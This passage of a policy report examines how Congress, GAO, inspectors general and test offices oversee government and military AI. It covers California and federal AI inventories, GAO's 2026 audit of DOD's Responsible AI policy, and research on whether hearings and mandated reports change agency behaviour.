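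The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June and listed six high-risk systems in use, including COMPAS and a Thomson Reuters tool for detecting unemployment fraud. The legal definition hadn't changed, and the prisons had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The first report was therefore wrong to count zero high-risk systems, and the error came from how agencies had read the definition.

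The department credits the better result to closer questioning, including meetings with agencies. Press coverage may also have helped, since both systems CalMatters had named were now on the list. However, the department describes interviewing only the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. This can catch entries that don't belong, and six agencies withdrew theirs with the department's agreement, but it can't find unreported systems at the roughly 165 agencies that reported none.

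The new entries vary in how much they would help a legislator. The unemployment tool's entry says that officials track false positives but omits the rate and the 2020 pause. Others are more useful. One discloses restrictions that a legislator could write a bill about. Prisoners with the highest score on a separate risk tool can't join certain reentry programs, and the corrections department can't change an automated score. A prisoner who thinks the score is wrong has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

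### What people have done with the inventories

Auditors, researchers and reporters use the federal inventories despite their flaws. GAO searched them for cases to include in its audit of AI purchases, although agency leaders had to point it to one recent use that wasn't listed. Researchers at Brookings used three years of inventories to study how AI is spreading through the government. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) used DHS's inventory to show that law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI.

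The most revealing entry so far may be the one for Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people by their faces and fingerprints. The press had already reported that the app existed, but the January 2026 inventory showed that ICE had used it since May 2025 without finishing an impact assessment, and without a fail-safe or a way for people to appeal, as FedScoop noted. ICE supplied these details itself in response to questions on the inventory form.

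It is harder to show that an inventory entry changed a program. By July, ICE had retired two high-impact tools, a résumé screener adopted only in January and the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely immigrants were to flee while their cases were pending. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short of the standards, and VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development.

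DHS didn't publicly explain its decisions. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't worked as ICE intended. The timing also fits the April deadline for agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacked safeguards. If the deadline was the cause, the rule behind it did more than publication to end the tool's use, since ICE had been using the Hurricane Score for seven years. The inventory did let outsiders see that ICE no longer used it.

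## What outside auditors found about military AI

Outsiders can check civilian agencies' inventories of their AI uses, but DOD doesn't have to submit one. The best independent evidence about military AI comes from people with legal access to the department: GAO's auditors, DOD's inspector general and the office that oversees its weapons tests.

The most recent broad audit is GAO's October 14, 2026 report on how DOD carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the review in its report on its version of the fiscal year 2025 NDAA.

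### What GAO examined

Responsible AI is DOD's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. DOD also expects it to speed up adoption, because people are more willing to use systems they trust. The policy began with ethical principles in February 2020. In May 2021, the Deputy Secretary issued a memo with six tenets for applying them. In 2022, DOD published a plan with 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", divided among its offices. The CDAO provides guidance and oversight, while the military services and other components do most of the work.

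The tenets cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring but have less force than a formal DOD instruction. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

GAO surveyed 10 components about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article that quotes the audit at length, lists the components as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and three agencies that deal with intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

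GAO reports that DOD counted 378 AI uses as of February 2026. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO's survey covered 10 uses, less than 3 percent of DOD's count, and GAO cautions that the results can't be generalized. The survey also relied on officials describing their own projects, so it could miss problems they didn't know about, such as a model misreading images taken in fog.

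### Three findings that DOD already knew

The audit's main findings are about how DOD manages Responsible AI centrally, so they don't depend on the small sample. GAO reported three problems, which Bot Mutiny relays with their sources:

- The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to share problems and practices, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.
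- The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026. DOD had authorized the posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist.
- DOD hadn't finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan as of April 2026.

Officials from four components told GAO that, during the months when the council had lapsed, they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own oversight structure and found it hard to learn what other components were doing.

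CDAO officials told GAO's auditors about the council and the vacancies, and the count of unfinished tasks came from the CDAO's own documents. DOD therefore already knew all three facts and could have reported them to Congress itself. The audit made a difference because GAO chose the questions, compared the answers with DOD's plans and published the result.

The dates also give some evidence on whether agencies behave better during an audit. GAO started work in September 2024, and the council stopped meeting within about four months, so the audit evidently didn't keep it going. The council resumed meeting in August 2025, the same month that GAO's survey closed and DOD moved the CDAO to a new part of the department. GAO's questions may have prompted the council to resume, but so may the reorganization. CDAO officials blamed the gap on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI.

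### What the 10 officials answered

The survey shows how far the policy had reached individual projects. The table gives GAO's results as EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny report them.

| Question | Answers from 10 components |
|---|---|
| Has the component begun to establish oversight bodies in its guidance? | 9 had |
| Has it begun to establish oversight activities in its guidance? | 7 had |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
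| Will someone continuously monitor the AI's output after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

The four offices that hadn't identified any risks may not have looked closely yet, since almost any military AI carries some risk in operation. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which could also explain some of the uncertainty about monitoring.

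The answers about requirements are harder to excuse on those grounds, because a project's requirements determine what its developers build. If the requirements don't mention monitoring, for example, a contractor may have no duty to provide it, and testers may have no standard to test against. Monitoring is also usually harder to add once the system is in use.

Officials also described obstacles that a committee could address. They told GAO that more access to people who know the guidelines would help, but the Responsible AI Division is short of such people. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems.

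### A strategy that puts speed first

In January 2026, during GAO's audit, Hegseth issued a new AI strategy, which GAO describes as emphasizing a "wartime footing". It calls for an "AI first" force, sets new timelines for development and requires metrics for how new AI affects the military's missions.

The strategy also says that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. DOD had associated the term with oversight and monitoring, but it now also covers removing a vendor's restrictions. If an official reports that a program complies with Responsible AI, a legislator would have to ask which meaning the official intends.

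In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth said that the national security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Some analysts had warned that the CDAO's move could sideline the office, but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it was a chance "to move much more quickly". He may be right that the CDAO can deliver AI faster, but the office could still be neglecting its oversight work.

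DOD has a reasonable defense. Monthly council meetings wouldn't necessarily make any weapon safer. The unfinished plan dates from a previous administration, and its successor might think that some of the 64 tasks aren't worth finishing. The January strategy directed the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with it, so DOD may eventually drop some of the tasks.

But DOD didn't make that argument in its response to the audit. In an email, it agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. GAO confirmed to NPR that DOD hadn't carried out either recommendation by October 22, though that was only eight days after the audit came out.

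### Whether Congress had already heard

The public can't know whether DOD had told Congress about these problems before GAO did. Committee staff may have heard about them in a private briefing, and DOD doesn't have to publish most of its reports to the defense committees. None of the eight AI reporting requirements in recent NDAAs specifically covers the council or the division's vacancies.

The Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2025) describes the CDAO as making good progress in its chapters on two objectives the office led, one on AI infrastructure and the other on partnerships. Those chapters mention neither the council nor the vacancies. The omission is weak evidence that DOD hid anything, because the fiscal year ended on September 30, 2024, probably before the council stopped meeting, and neither objective is mainly about Responsible AI.

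The same chapters show that an agency can be candid about some results and flatter itself on others. DOD acknowledged that it had integrated no new data capabilities into its work with allies, against a target of two. But it also reported taking an average of 63 days to adopt AI and data tools, against a target of 60.75, and declared that target met. The measure's title refers to the time from conceiving of a problem to delivering a capability, but after a change during the year, DOD measured the time from the government's first engagement to the signing of a contract. DOD could therefore count a tool as adopted while troops were still waiting for it.

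A committee could have caught the missed target by comparing two numbers on the page, but it would have needed to read the explanation more closely to see that the measure did not cover anything after the contract.

*Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that DOD had also set targets for completing the Responsible AI plan: 56 percent by fiscal year 2024, 76 percent by 2025 and 84 percent by 2026. GAO's figures imply that DOD had completed 35 of the 64 tasks, or about 55 percent, by April 2026. If the reported targets are right, DOD was still just short of the first one a year and a half after it was due. Had DOD accurately reported its progress against the targets each year, Congress would have learned of the delay long before the audit. The public record shows no such target for the council's meetings.

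In a separate statement, written no earlier than late October 2024, the Department of Defense (DOD) said that it "remains at the forefront of responsible AI adoption". It cited the ethical principles, the 2022 plan and a toolkit that it regularly updates, all of which it had published. But the council stopped meeting at around the same time, and the statement gave no hint of this. Officials later gave work on a toolkit as one of the reasons for the lapse.

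GAO's findings were public, so reporters could use them within days. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) drew attention to the vacancies. NPR asked the Pentagon when it would make the changes GAO recommended and got no response.

### What DOD did with earlier recommendations

GAO had already audited DOD's AI strategy and its AI workforce, each time because of a provision in a House committee report. It made seven recommendations in its March 2022 report and three in its December 2023 report. The table shows GAO's latest update on each.

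| Recommendation | What DOD did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: Make AI strategies more comprehensive | Issued a new strategy in November 2023 | Implemented |
| 2022: Set times for reviewing the strategy | Described a yearly review in 2024 guidance | Implemented |
| 2022: Plan how to complete DOD's own AI inventory | Gave the White House budget office a roadmap | Implemented |
| 2022: Define outcomes and performance indicators | Set goals and described a process for choosing indicators | Implemented |
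| 2022: Plan the growth of a shared AI development platform | Wrote a roadmap, then discontinued the platform in favor of others | Implemented |
| 2022: Agree on common AI terms | Issued a lexicon in September 2023 | Implemented |
| 2022: Define who does what when components collaborate on AI | Issued a charter for the CDAO, but not the companion directive | Open |
| 2023: Make someone responsible for identifying the AI workforce | Promised to finish by the end of March 2027 | Open |
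| 2023: Set a timeline for that work | Promised to label AI jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money | Open |
| 2023: Align the personnel plan with DOD's AI plans | Made some changes, but still used inconsistent terms | Partly addressed |

Six out of seven looks like a good record for the 2022 audit, and GAO's influence is fairly clear in at least one case, the lexicon, which DOD issued in response to GAO's recommendation. GAO's influence on the inventory roadmap is less clear, because DOD produced the roadmap after the White House budget office asked for a plan to track AI investments. GAO accepted the roadmap as meeting its recommendation, but the White House request may have mattered more.

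The underlying problem can also remain after GAO marks a recommendation "implemented". GAO closed the recommendation on performance indicators after DOD described how it would choose and review them. Yet in 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the CDAO was counting completed tasks but had no metrics for whether DOD was putting Responsible AI into practice. Similarly, DOD has a lexicon, but GAO found that its personnel plan still put AI workers under both "innovation workforce" and "digital talent".

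DOD was better at producing documents than at settling who was in charge or finding money and people. GAO found in 2023 that DOD couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. This makes it hard for DOD to know how many AI experts it lacks, beyond obvious cases like seven empty posts in one division. DOD partly agreed with GAO's recommendations and sent it a plan in August 2024, but had given no further information by September 2025.

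### The inspector general and the charter

DOD's inspector general looked at the CDAO in November 2024 and found some of the same confusion. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* covers how the office governs and buys AI. In a press release, the inspector general said that missing policy had caused confusion between the CDAO and the department's chief information officer. It warned that DOD might not get the full benefit of AI as a result, so its objection wasn't that the department was moving too fast.

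The inspector general recommended that the CDAO publish a plan for working with the components on performance measures and finish its governing policy. The evaluation's table listed one recommendation as closed and the other as "resolved", which means that managers have agreed to act or have proposed a suitable fix but may not have carried it out yet.

The CDAO's charter came out in November 2024, and an official from the inspector general's office told Federal News Network that the evaluation had helped speed it up. GAO had been asking DOD to define roles and responsibilities since 2022, so the evaluation and GAO's requests probably both helped. An instruction for carrying out the charter was still in draft.

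An audit can get an office to write down who is responsible for what, but a reorganization can make that document obsolete within months. When DOD moved the CDAO in August 2025, it also ordered a rewrite of the charter. A year later, officials told GAO that they were still coordinating the new charter and its companion directive and expected to finish by April 2027, five years after GAO made its recommendation.

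### Why GAO asked Congress to step in

GAO can recommend changes but can't order DOD to make them. If DOD agrees with a recommendation but misses the date it promised, the main consequence is that GAO continues to list the recommendation as open.

In October 2026, GAO therefore recommended that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May, according to Bot Mutiny. The new findings closely resemble the old ones. In 2022, GAO found that DOD hadn't defined who does what when its components work together on AI, and in 2026 the council where they were supposed to collaborate had no charter. In 2023, GAO found that DOD couldn't measure its AI workforce, and in 2026 the Responsible AI Division was 70 percent vacant.

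If Congress agreed, DOD would have a legal duty with a deadline instead of advice it could put off. The NDAA for fiscal year 2027 is an obvious place for such an order, but the House had passed its version and the Senate committee had written its own before the audit came out, so negotiators would have to add the order late. Congress would probably find it easier to require a charter than to make the council useful, since council members can send junior staff or meet without deciding anything.

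### Slow audits and opaque models

GAO's audit took about 25 months, from September 2024 to October 2026. Its survey closed on August 14, 2025, so the answers were 14 months old when Congress received them. Some of GAO's information on the 10 projects was from as late as March 2026, but in the meantime DOD had moved the CDAO, adopted a new AI strategy and launched GenAI.mil. The workforce audit took almost as long, from January 2022 to December 2023, according to DefenseScoop.

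An audit this slow is of little use to a committee deciding whether to let DOD field a particular model this year. It is more useful for problems that last. GAO's findings on vacancies and unclear authority were still current because DOD hadn't fixed either problem.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force told GAO its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the Air Force doesn't know what data trained a model, GAO can't learn it from the Air Force's files, even with more time. Auditors can still establish that the Air Force lacks the information, which Congress would benefit from knowing before it pays for the model. But they can't judge from those files whether the model is safe.

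### Evidence from tests

Testing can reveal faults that nobody in the program office has noticed or written down, even in an opaque model. DOD's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of how well systems work in realistic combat conditions. The office is part of DOD but independent of the programs it assesses, and it must by law report to Congress every year. DOT&E can report what happened when troops used a system, whereas program managers describe their own systems and GAO mostly examines documents and interviews officials.

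According to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2024, the office had 265 systems on its oversight list that September. During the year, it approved 24 overall test strategies or master plans, rejected one, and approved 65 individual test plans. It also published 47 reports, including 29 that evaluated systems for the services, Congress or the Secretary of Defense.

In the Department of Defense (DOD)'s performance report for that year, the office said it was still developing new methods for testing systems that use AI. Douglas Schmidt, then its director, said it needed "the means to evaluate AI-enabled systems". The oversight list also covers military systems of every kind, from ships to software, while DOD counts 378 uses for AI alone. Many of those uses are presumably not on the list, particularly small tools that DOD didn't buy as major programs.

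In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 people to 46. His memo said some of the office's work was redundant, not required by law, and slowing weapons delivery. This criticism has some merit, since the military services run most of the tests themselves and DOT&E mainly reviews their plans and results. But independent review matters most when a service badly wants a system and may be tempted to test it less rigorously.

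If the oversight list had stayed at 265 systems, the staff cut would have raised the workload from about three systems per person to about six. DOT&E could respond by dropping systems from its list, reading fewer plans closely or sending fewer people to watch tests. Congress would still receive a yearly report in each case, so it could learn little about the effect of the cuts from the fact that a report arrived. A committee could compare the number of systems under oversight and the number of detailed evaluations with the 2024 figures, and ask which AI systems DOT&E staff had watched being tested.

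## Whether reports and hearings change what agencies do

Even if Congress receives an accurate report on time, the agency may change nothing. Only a few large studies have measured how agencies respond to oversight, and they mostly cover hearings. When Feinstein published his study of hearings in 2018, most of the evidence came from case studies of particular agencies or issues. Research on mandated reports has also used case studies. For example, the Virginia Tech dissertation *Congressional Reporting* (2006) drew its lessons from selected agency cases. Such studies can show how a particular report affected an agency, but they can't establish how often reports have an effect.

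### Two decades of improper payments

The closest thing to a direct test concerns improper payments, which are payments an agency shouldn't have made or that it made in the wrong amount. Examples include unemployment benefits for a fraudulent claimant and Medicare payments for treatment that wasn't medically necessary. Improper payments totaled $247 billion in fiscal year 2022.

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) examines improper payments because they avoid two difficulties that usually prevent studies of whether oversight works. Agencies do such different things that their performance is hard to compare, but the share of payments that are improper means much the same thing everywhere. Members of Congress often disagree about what an agency should do, but both parties want fewer improper payments.

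They collected improper payment rates for fiscal years 2000 to 2021 and matched them with hearings on the subject, of which Congress held 80 between 2003 and 2021. Their main model is:

rate = agency effect + year effect + β × (hearing this year) + γ × (years since last hearing) + error

The agency effect accounts for lasting differences between agencies, such as the Treasury's trouble verifying claims for one large tax credit. The year effect accounts for anything that affects all agencies in a given year, such as a new law. The most important number is γ, the change in the rate for each year after an agency's official testifies. Ban and Hill expected any improvement to be gradual, because agencies need time to retrain staff and replace software.

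The estimated γ was about −0.1 percentage points for whole agencies and −0.17 for individual programs. These improvements are small compared with the average improper payment rate, which rose from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021. One highway program made $697 million in improper payments in 2021. Lowering its rate by 0.2 points would have saved $99 million and still left almost $600 million.

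The size of the effect depends on the model, though. In a model with a single lasting drop after a hearing, the drop is 1.5 points, about a quarter of the 2021 average. Another method, which avoids comparisons with agencies that have already had a hearing, finds no substantial effect, but its estimates are imprecise. Committees also chose which agencies to question, so those agencies might have been about to improve anyway. Ban and Hill found that earlier changes in an agency's rate didn't predict a hearing, which makes this less likely. Hearings probably help, but the evidence is consistent with anything from almost no benefit to a fairly useful one.

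Ban and Hill also looked at other ways to pressure agencies. The committee reports in this table are those Congress writes to explain its spending bills.

| Tool | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 80 hearings, 2003 to 2021 | Rate falls 0.1 to 0.17 points a year afterwards |
| Letters and other contacts from members | 34,419 contacts with 11 agencies, 2005 to 2014 | Only 80 concerned payment problems |
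| House Appropriations Committee reports | 75 reports that mention improper payments | Small declines, too uncertain to show an effect |
| Laws and executive actions | Changes in 2010, 2013, 2014 and 2020 | Rate fell by at most 1.25 points from 2009 to 2013, with no clear decline after the later changes |

The result for letters doesn't show that letters fail, only that members hardly used them for this purpose.

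Two laws on improper payments are the closest thing here to evidence on mandated reports. A 2002 law required agencies to estimate the improper payments in their larger programs and report the causes and what they were doing about them. A 2010 law added yearly audits by inspectors general. The average improper payment rate then fell from around 5 percent in 2009 to 3.75 percent in 2013, but it began rising again after 2016. It's hard to say how much of the decline the 2010 law caused, because President Obama had issued an executive order on the subject eight months earlier. The laws also applied to every agency at once, so there were no other agencies to compare.

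Without the reports, committees wouldn't have known the rates, and Ban and Hill would have had no data. These estimates can't capture that benefit. But Congress has had this information for two decades, and the problem is about as bad as it was at the start. Ban and Hill doubt that more information would solve it.

### What payment errors suggest about AI programs

Ban and Hill consider improper payments a favorable case for oversight because Congress and successive presidents wanted the same thing. In military AI, the administration wants speed, while some members of Congress want tighter limits. Military AI also has no equivalent of the improper payment rate, so a committee would struggle to tell whether a program had improved after a hearing. Hearings and reports therefore probably do even less for AI than for improper payments.

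But AI programs may be easier to change in some ways. A senior official can stop an AI weapon by refusing to approve it, while no official can stop all improper payments, which have many causes, including missing paperwork, poor computer systems and fraud by claimants. Ban and Hill also suggest that oversight may work best when the opposing party can use it to embarrass the president, and autonomous weapons offer more opportunity for that than payment errors do. The study therefore shows roughly how slowly a large agency responds to Congress, but it doesn't provide an estimate for AI programs.

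One of its findings should apply fairly well to AI programs. Agencies' measured rates seemed to rise by about 0.6 points in the year of a hearing, though this estimate is very uncertain. After reading the transcripts, Ban and Hill concluded that agencies had probably started looking harder for errors. If DOD has to record AI failures and near misses, as the Senate's defense bill proposes, the number of recorded incidents might also rise after a hearing because program offices had begun to count properly. If a committee punished them for the increase, they would have a reason to stop looking.

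### Whether old problems come back

Feinstein studied a much wider range of problems. He collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012, using inspector general reports, GAO's lists of top challenges, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For each criticism, he checked whether Congress held a hearing within a year. He then checked whether the same sources contained another criticism of that agency on the same type of issue during the following year.

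Congress doesn't choose hearing topics at random, so Feinstein paired each problem that received a hearing with one that didn't. The problems in each pair came from the same two-year Congress and subject area, and were similar in other ways, such as press attention and the political leanings of the agency and committee.

Problems that received a hearing recurred 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 40.9 percent for the others, a relative reduction of about 18.5 percent. Feinstein says hearings prevent 47 problems a year from recurring, but his recurrence rates imply about 18. Congress held hearings on about 236 of these problems a year, and the gap between the two rates is 7.6 percentage points.

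The benefit appeared under both unified and divided government. For the most politically salient problems, such as the rules an agency issues and the ethics of its appointees, the estimated reduction was 14.6 percent, which wasn't statistically significant. Disputes about military AI probably belong in this group.

Feinstein's measure also has a weakness, which is that it tracks whether critics complained again rather than whether the agency fixed the problem. An editorial board may lose interest or an inspector general move on even if the problem remains.

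One of his examples shows how much the response can vary within one agency. After faulty Firestone tires killed more than a hundred people, Congress passed a law in 2000 that gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration several tasks. In January 2002, an inspector general reported problems with the agency's work, and a House subcommittee held a hearing the next month.

- The agency had missed its deadline for a system to detect vehicle defects. Members criticized the delay, and the agency finished the first phase nine months later.
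- It had also missed its deadline for a rule requiring tire pressure warnings in new cars. Members criticized that too. The agency issued a rule in June, but a court struck it down for falling short of the law, and the agency still hadn't finished a replacement in September 2004.
- The inspector general wanted analysts to review one another's decisions about recalls. No member raised this at the hearing, but the inspector general praised the agency there for its response.
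- The inspector general had criticized cost overruns. Members ignored them, and they continued.

The third item is the most relevant to mandated reports, because the agency responded to a written criticism without pressure from a hearing. It was also the easiest to fix, since the agency had only a handful of analysts. That fits DOD's record with GAO's recommendations on AI. DOD readily wrote a list of common terms but struggled to decide who was responsible for what.

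### More committees, less control

Many problems never get a hearing. Feinstein argues that a committee sometimes ignores an agency's failings because it fears that a hearing would prompt Congress to pass a law the committee dislikes. He therefore recommends giving several committees authority over the same agency, so that one can act if another won't. Feinstein's *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence* also found that committees pay more attention to agencies whose leaders need Senate confirmation.

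Other research gives a reason to be wary of adding committees. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) uses a survey of federal executives who ran programs in 2007 and 2008, and 2,225 people in 128 agencies and bureaus answered at least part of it. Each executive rated how much influence congressional committees, the White House and others had over the agency's policy. The researchers subtracted the rating for Congress from the rating for the White House to get a score from −4 (Congress dominates) to +4 (the White House dominates).

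A 2014 summary from Vanderbilt University's Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions says the balance of influence over an agency shifted toward the White House as more committees were involved with the agency. This held after accounting for how complex the agency's work was and how much it mattered to the president's agenda.

One plausible reason is that committees, unlike a president, have to agree on a response, and each may want something different from the agency. Some can also block a bill that the others support. Another is that a committee may do less because it expects another to do the work. In an extreme case, 108 committees and subcommittees oversaw the Department of Homeland Security.

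The survey is limited because only a third of the executives responded, and they worked under a Republican president facing a Democratic Congress. It also measures only perceived influence, but perceptions matter because an official who thinks the White House has more influence will probably act accordingly. Unlike a count of hearings, a survey can pick up officials' fear of Congress when Congress hasn't visibly acted.

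Feinstein's findings and those of Clinton and colleagues could both be right. Adding committees might produce more hearings while making it harder for Congress to agree on what it wants. Similarly, sending an AI report to several committees gives it more potential readers, but each committee might assume another is checking it.

### Reports that outlive their purpose

A reporting requirement can last long after anyone needs the information. In 2010, Congress told the White House budget office to list the reports that agencies considered outdated or duplicative. In the conference paper *Report Stalemate*, Dionne (2016) traced 319 of the nearly 400 listed requirements through the law.

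The State Department had been required since 1978 to report on Cyprus every two months, but the budget office said the reports had contained nothing new for many years. The Energy Department had been required since 1981 to report quarterly on the dissemination of classified nuclear information, and the objection to those reports was that neither the public nor Congress was interested.

Dionne sees these reports as part of a bargain between the President and Congress. Reports take up the executive's time and benefit only Congress, so presidents want fewer of them. But repealing a reporting requirement takes a new law, and Congress has little reason to pass one without getting something in return. An opposition Congress can demand a concession, and the President usually won't give up much to end a minor annoyance.

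The data fit this account. When the President's party didn't control Congress, the requirements were roughly 85 to 95 percent less likely to be repealed, weakened or strengthened at any given time. An opposition Congress has difficulty making reports tougher because the President can threaten a veto, and few members would risk a major bill over a report. The exact percentages are uncertain because Congress strengthened these requirements only 23 times and weakened them 21 times. The sample also includes only requirements that agencies already wanted to drop.

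Dionne assumes that a president learns nothing from a mandated report that he couldn't learn internally. That assumption seems too strong for DOD, which struggled for years to identify its own AI workforce. A reporting requirement can force a department to collect facts that its leaders could have asked for but didn't.

Dionne also suggests that the executive loses less from reporting requirements than from stronger constraints, such as moving authority to an independent agency. This fits Lee Hamilton's view of reports as a face-saving measure. A growing number of reporting requirements could therefore be a sign that Congress keeps failing to get the limits it wants.

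### Who has time to read them

The agency complaints on the budget office's list are weak evidence that nobody reads the reports, because the agencies wanted to stop writing them. GAO heard that defense committee staff do use some of DOD's reports. Congress doesn't appear to keep a general record of which reports its staff open, so it's hard to say whether most are read.

The volume of reports alone suggests that staff have to be selective. GAO reported 1,429 new DOD requirements for fiscal year 2020, which would come to about 27 documents a week if each produced one. The real number is lower, but the same staff also draft the defense bill and prepare for hearings.

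Feinstein writes that hundreds of committee staff work on oversight, with thousands more at GAO, the Congressional Research Service and other support agencies. Members also assign some of their personal staff to it.

Reports on military AI are harder to divide among staff, because a staffer needs a security clearance to read a classified annex and enough technical knowledge to notice what is missing from it. If a report says that a targeting model identified 95 percent of vehicles correctly, a reader with that knowledge would ask whether the test included bad weather, decoys and civilian trucks. There is no obvious public count of committee staff who have both the clearance and the knowledge, so outsiders can't tell whether such a report would get a serious reading.

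More staff wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Ban and Hill think a better-equipped Congress might do more and better oversight, but they point out that Congress already understood the scale of improper payments. Expertise probably matters more for AI than for improper payments, because legislators often don't yet know what has gone wrong with AI.

### How a report might still change a program

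None of these studies rules out a large deterrent effect from reports. Ban and Hill measured what a hearing adds when every agency already knows that Congress could call one. Feinstein notes that an agency may give in to a committee to avoid a hearing, which his data would miss. If the prospect of reporting to Congress makes all program managers a little more careful, comparing agencies won't reveal the effect.

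Committees can also use reports to question officials later. At a 2016 hearing on improper payments, Representative Mark Meadows asked a health department official what the department would do differently before "this same report" came out the next year. He could ask that because the report contained a number he could check again the next year. The yearly lists of autonomous weapons don't have to include a comparable measure, such as a failure rate.

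A report may also help people inside the agency who already want a change. A committee's chief oversight counsel told Ban and Hill that when members hold a hearing and yell at an agency, "it actually does matter". A staff director on another committee said hearings seem to make senior executives pay more attention to an issue. A mandated report might do the same on a smaller scale. For example, an engineer worried about a model's security would have a better chance of getting money to fix a flaw if the department had to describe it to Congress. This is plausible, but neither study tested it.

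Finally, a report can inform the next law. Agencies' reports and dozens of hearings on improper payments preceded a law that took effect in January 2013 and required agencies to check awards against databases, including records of deaths. Congress took about a decade to move from asking about the problem to changing how agencies worked.

The provisions on autonomous weapons are a more recent test. Congress added a reporting requirement in each of the last three defense laws, but the dates suggest that earlier reports did not prompt the later requirements. DOD last updated its directive before it had to report changes, and the first yearly lists were due 13 days after Congress required notices of waivers. Unless DOD sent the lists early, Congress probably wrote all three requirements before it received a report under any of them.

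None of the three stops DOD from fielding a weapon or waiving a review. The fiscal year 2027 defense bill is the first that the yearly lists could have informed. The Senate committee's plan to put the review process into law would limit DOD if Congress enacted it. The lists may have helped persuade senators that they needed a legal limit, but so may the administration's changes to Pentagon policy, which senators could have learned about from the news.

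## When a report is tied to money or to a program's survival

Laws that require reports often specify no consequence if the agency sends nothing. Courts mostly stay out of disputes over these reports, and a President can avoid part of a reporting duty without openly refusing it. Enforcement therefore falls to Congress, which sometimes writes a penalty into the law, usually by withholding money until the report arrives.

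### Why outsiders can't sue over a poor report

The leading case involves an agreement Congress approved in 1986, which let citizens of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands live and work freely in the United States. Congress didn't want the agreement to harm Hawaii or the US territories, so it required a yearly report on the effects there. The Interior Department sent one report in 1989 and then nothing for seven years. In November 1995, Hawaii, Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and a Guam legislator sued. Ten months later, Interior sent a report covering the whole period.

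The governments argued that the new report was inadequate, and a district court agreed. It ordered Interior to report every year, include the financial impact, and explain its data and methods. An appeals court reversed that order. In *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998), Judge Rymer wrote that "no legal consequences flow from the report". Congress didn't have to read the report or act on it, so a better one wouldn't necessarily bring the governments any help, and a court couldn't order Congress to help them. The history of the case supports her point, since Congress gave Guam money for the agreement's costs in 1995, after six years without a report.

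Rymer relied on a 1988 decision, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Hodel*. Congress had told the Interior Secretary to explain in detail why he rejected any of California's proposals on offshore leasing, and California complained that his explanation wasn't detailed enough. The court in that case thought Congress should decide whether an answer addressed to Congress was sufficient. It also couldn't find a workable standard for how much detail to require, and it worried about a large number of lawsuits over missing reports.

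Neither decision directly addresses an agency that sends nothing. The Interior Secretary had responded in the California case, and by 1998 the department was sending its Pacific reports every year. Suing may have helped the Pacific governments, since the overdue report arrived while their case was pending.

In a later case, *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007), a federal district court in California ordered the Bush administration to produce a climate research plan and a national assessment of climate change, both overdue. The administration released the assessment in May 2008. It had produced neither document when it was sued, and the law gave the public a right to comment on the plan. Outsiders therefore seem to have a better chance of winning in court when the agency has produced nothing and the law intends the document partly for them. Most of the AI reports DOD owes go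 only to committees, so they would not meet the second condition.

A certification can be easier to challenge than a report. Rymer distinguished her case from one about Japanese whaling, in which the law required the Commerce Secretary to certify any country whose fishing undermined a conservation agreement. Certification automatically triggered sanctions, so the Secretary's refusal to certify Japan also had legal consequences, and a court could review it. By the same reasoning, a court may be more willing to examine a document that releases money or saves a program than one that only informs Congress. A challenger would still have to show that the decision had harmed them.

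### Whether Congress could sue

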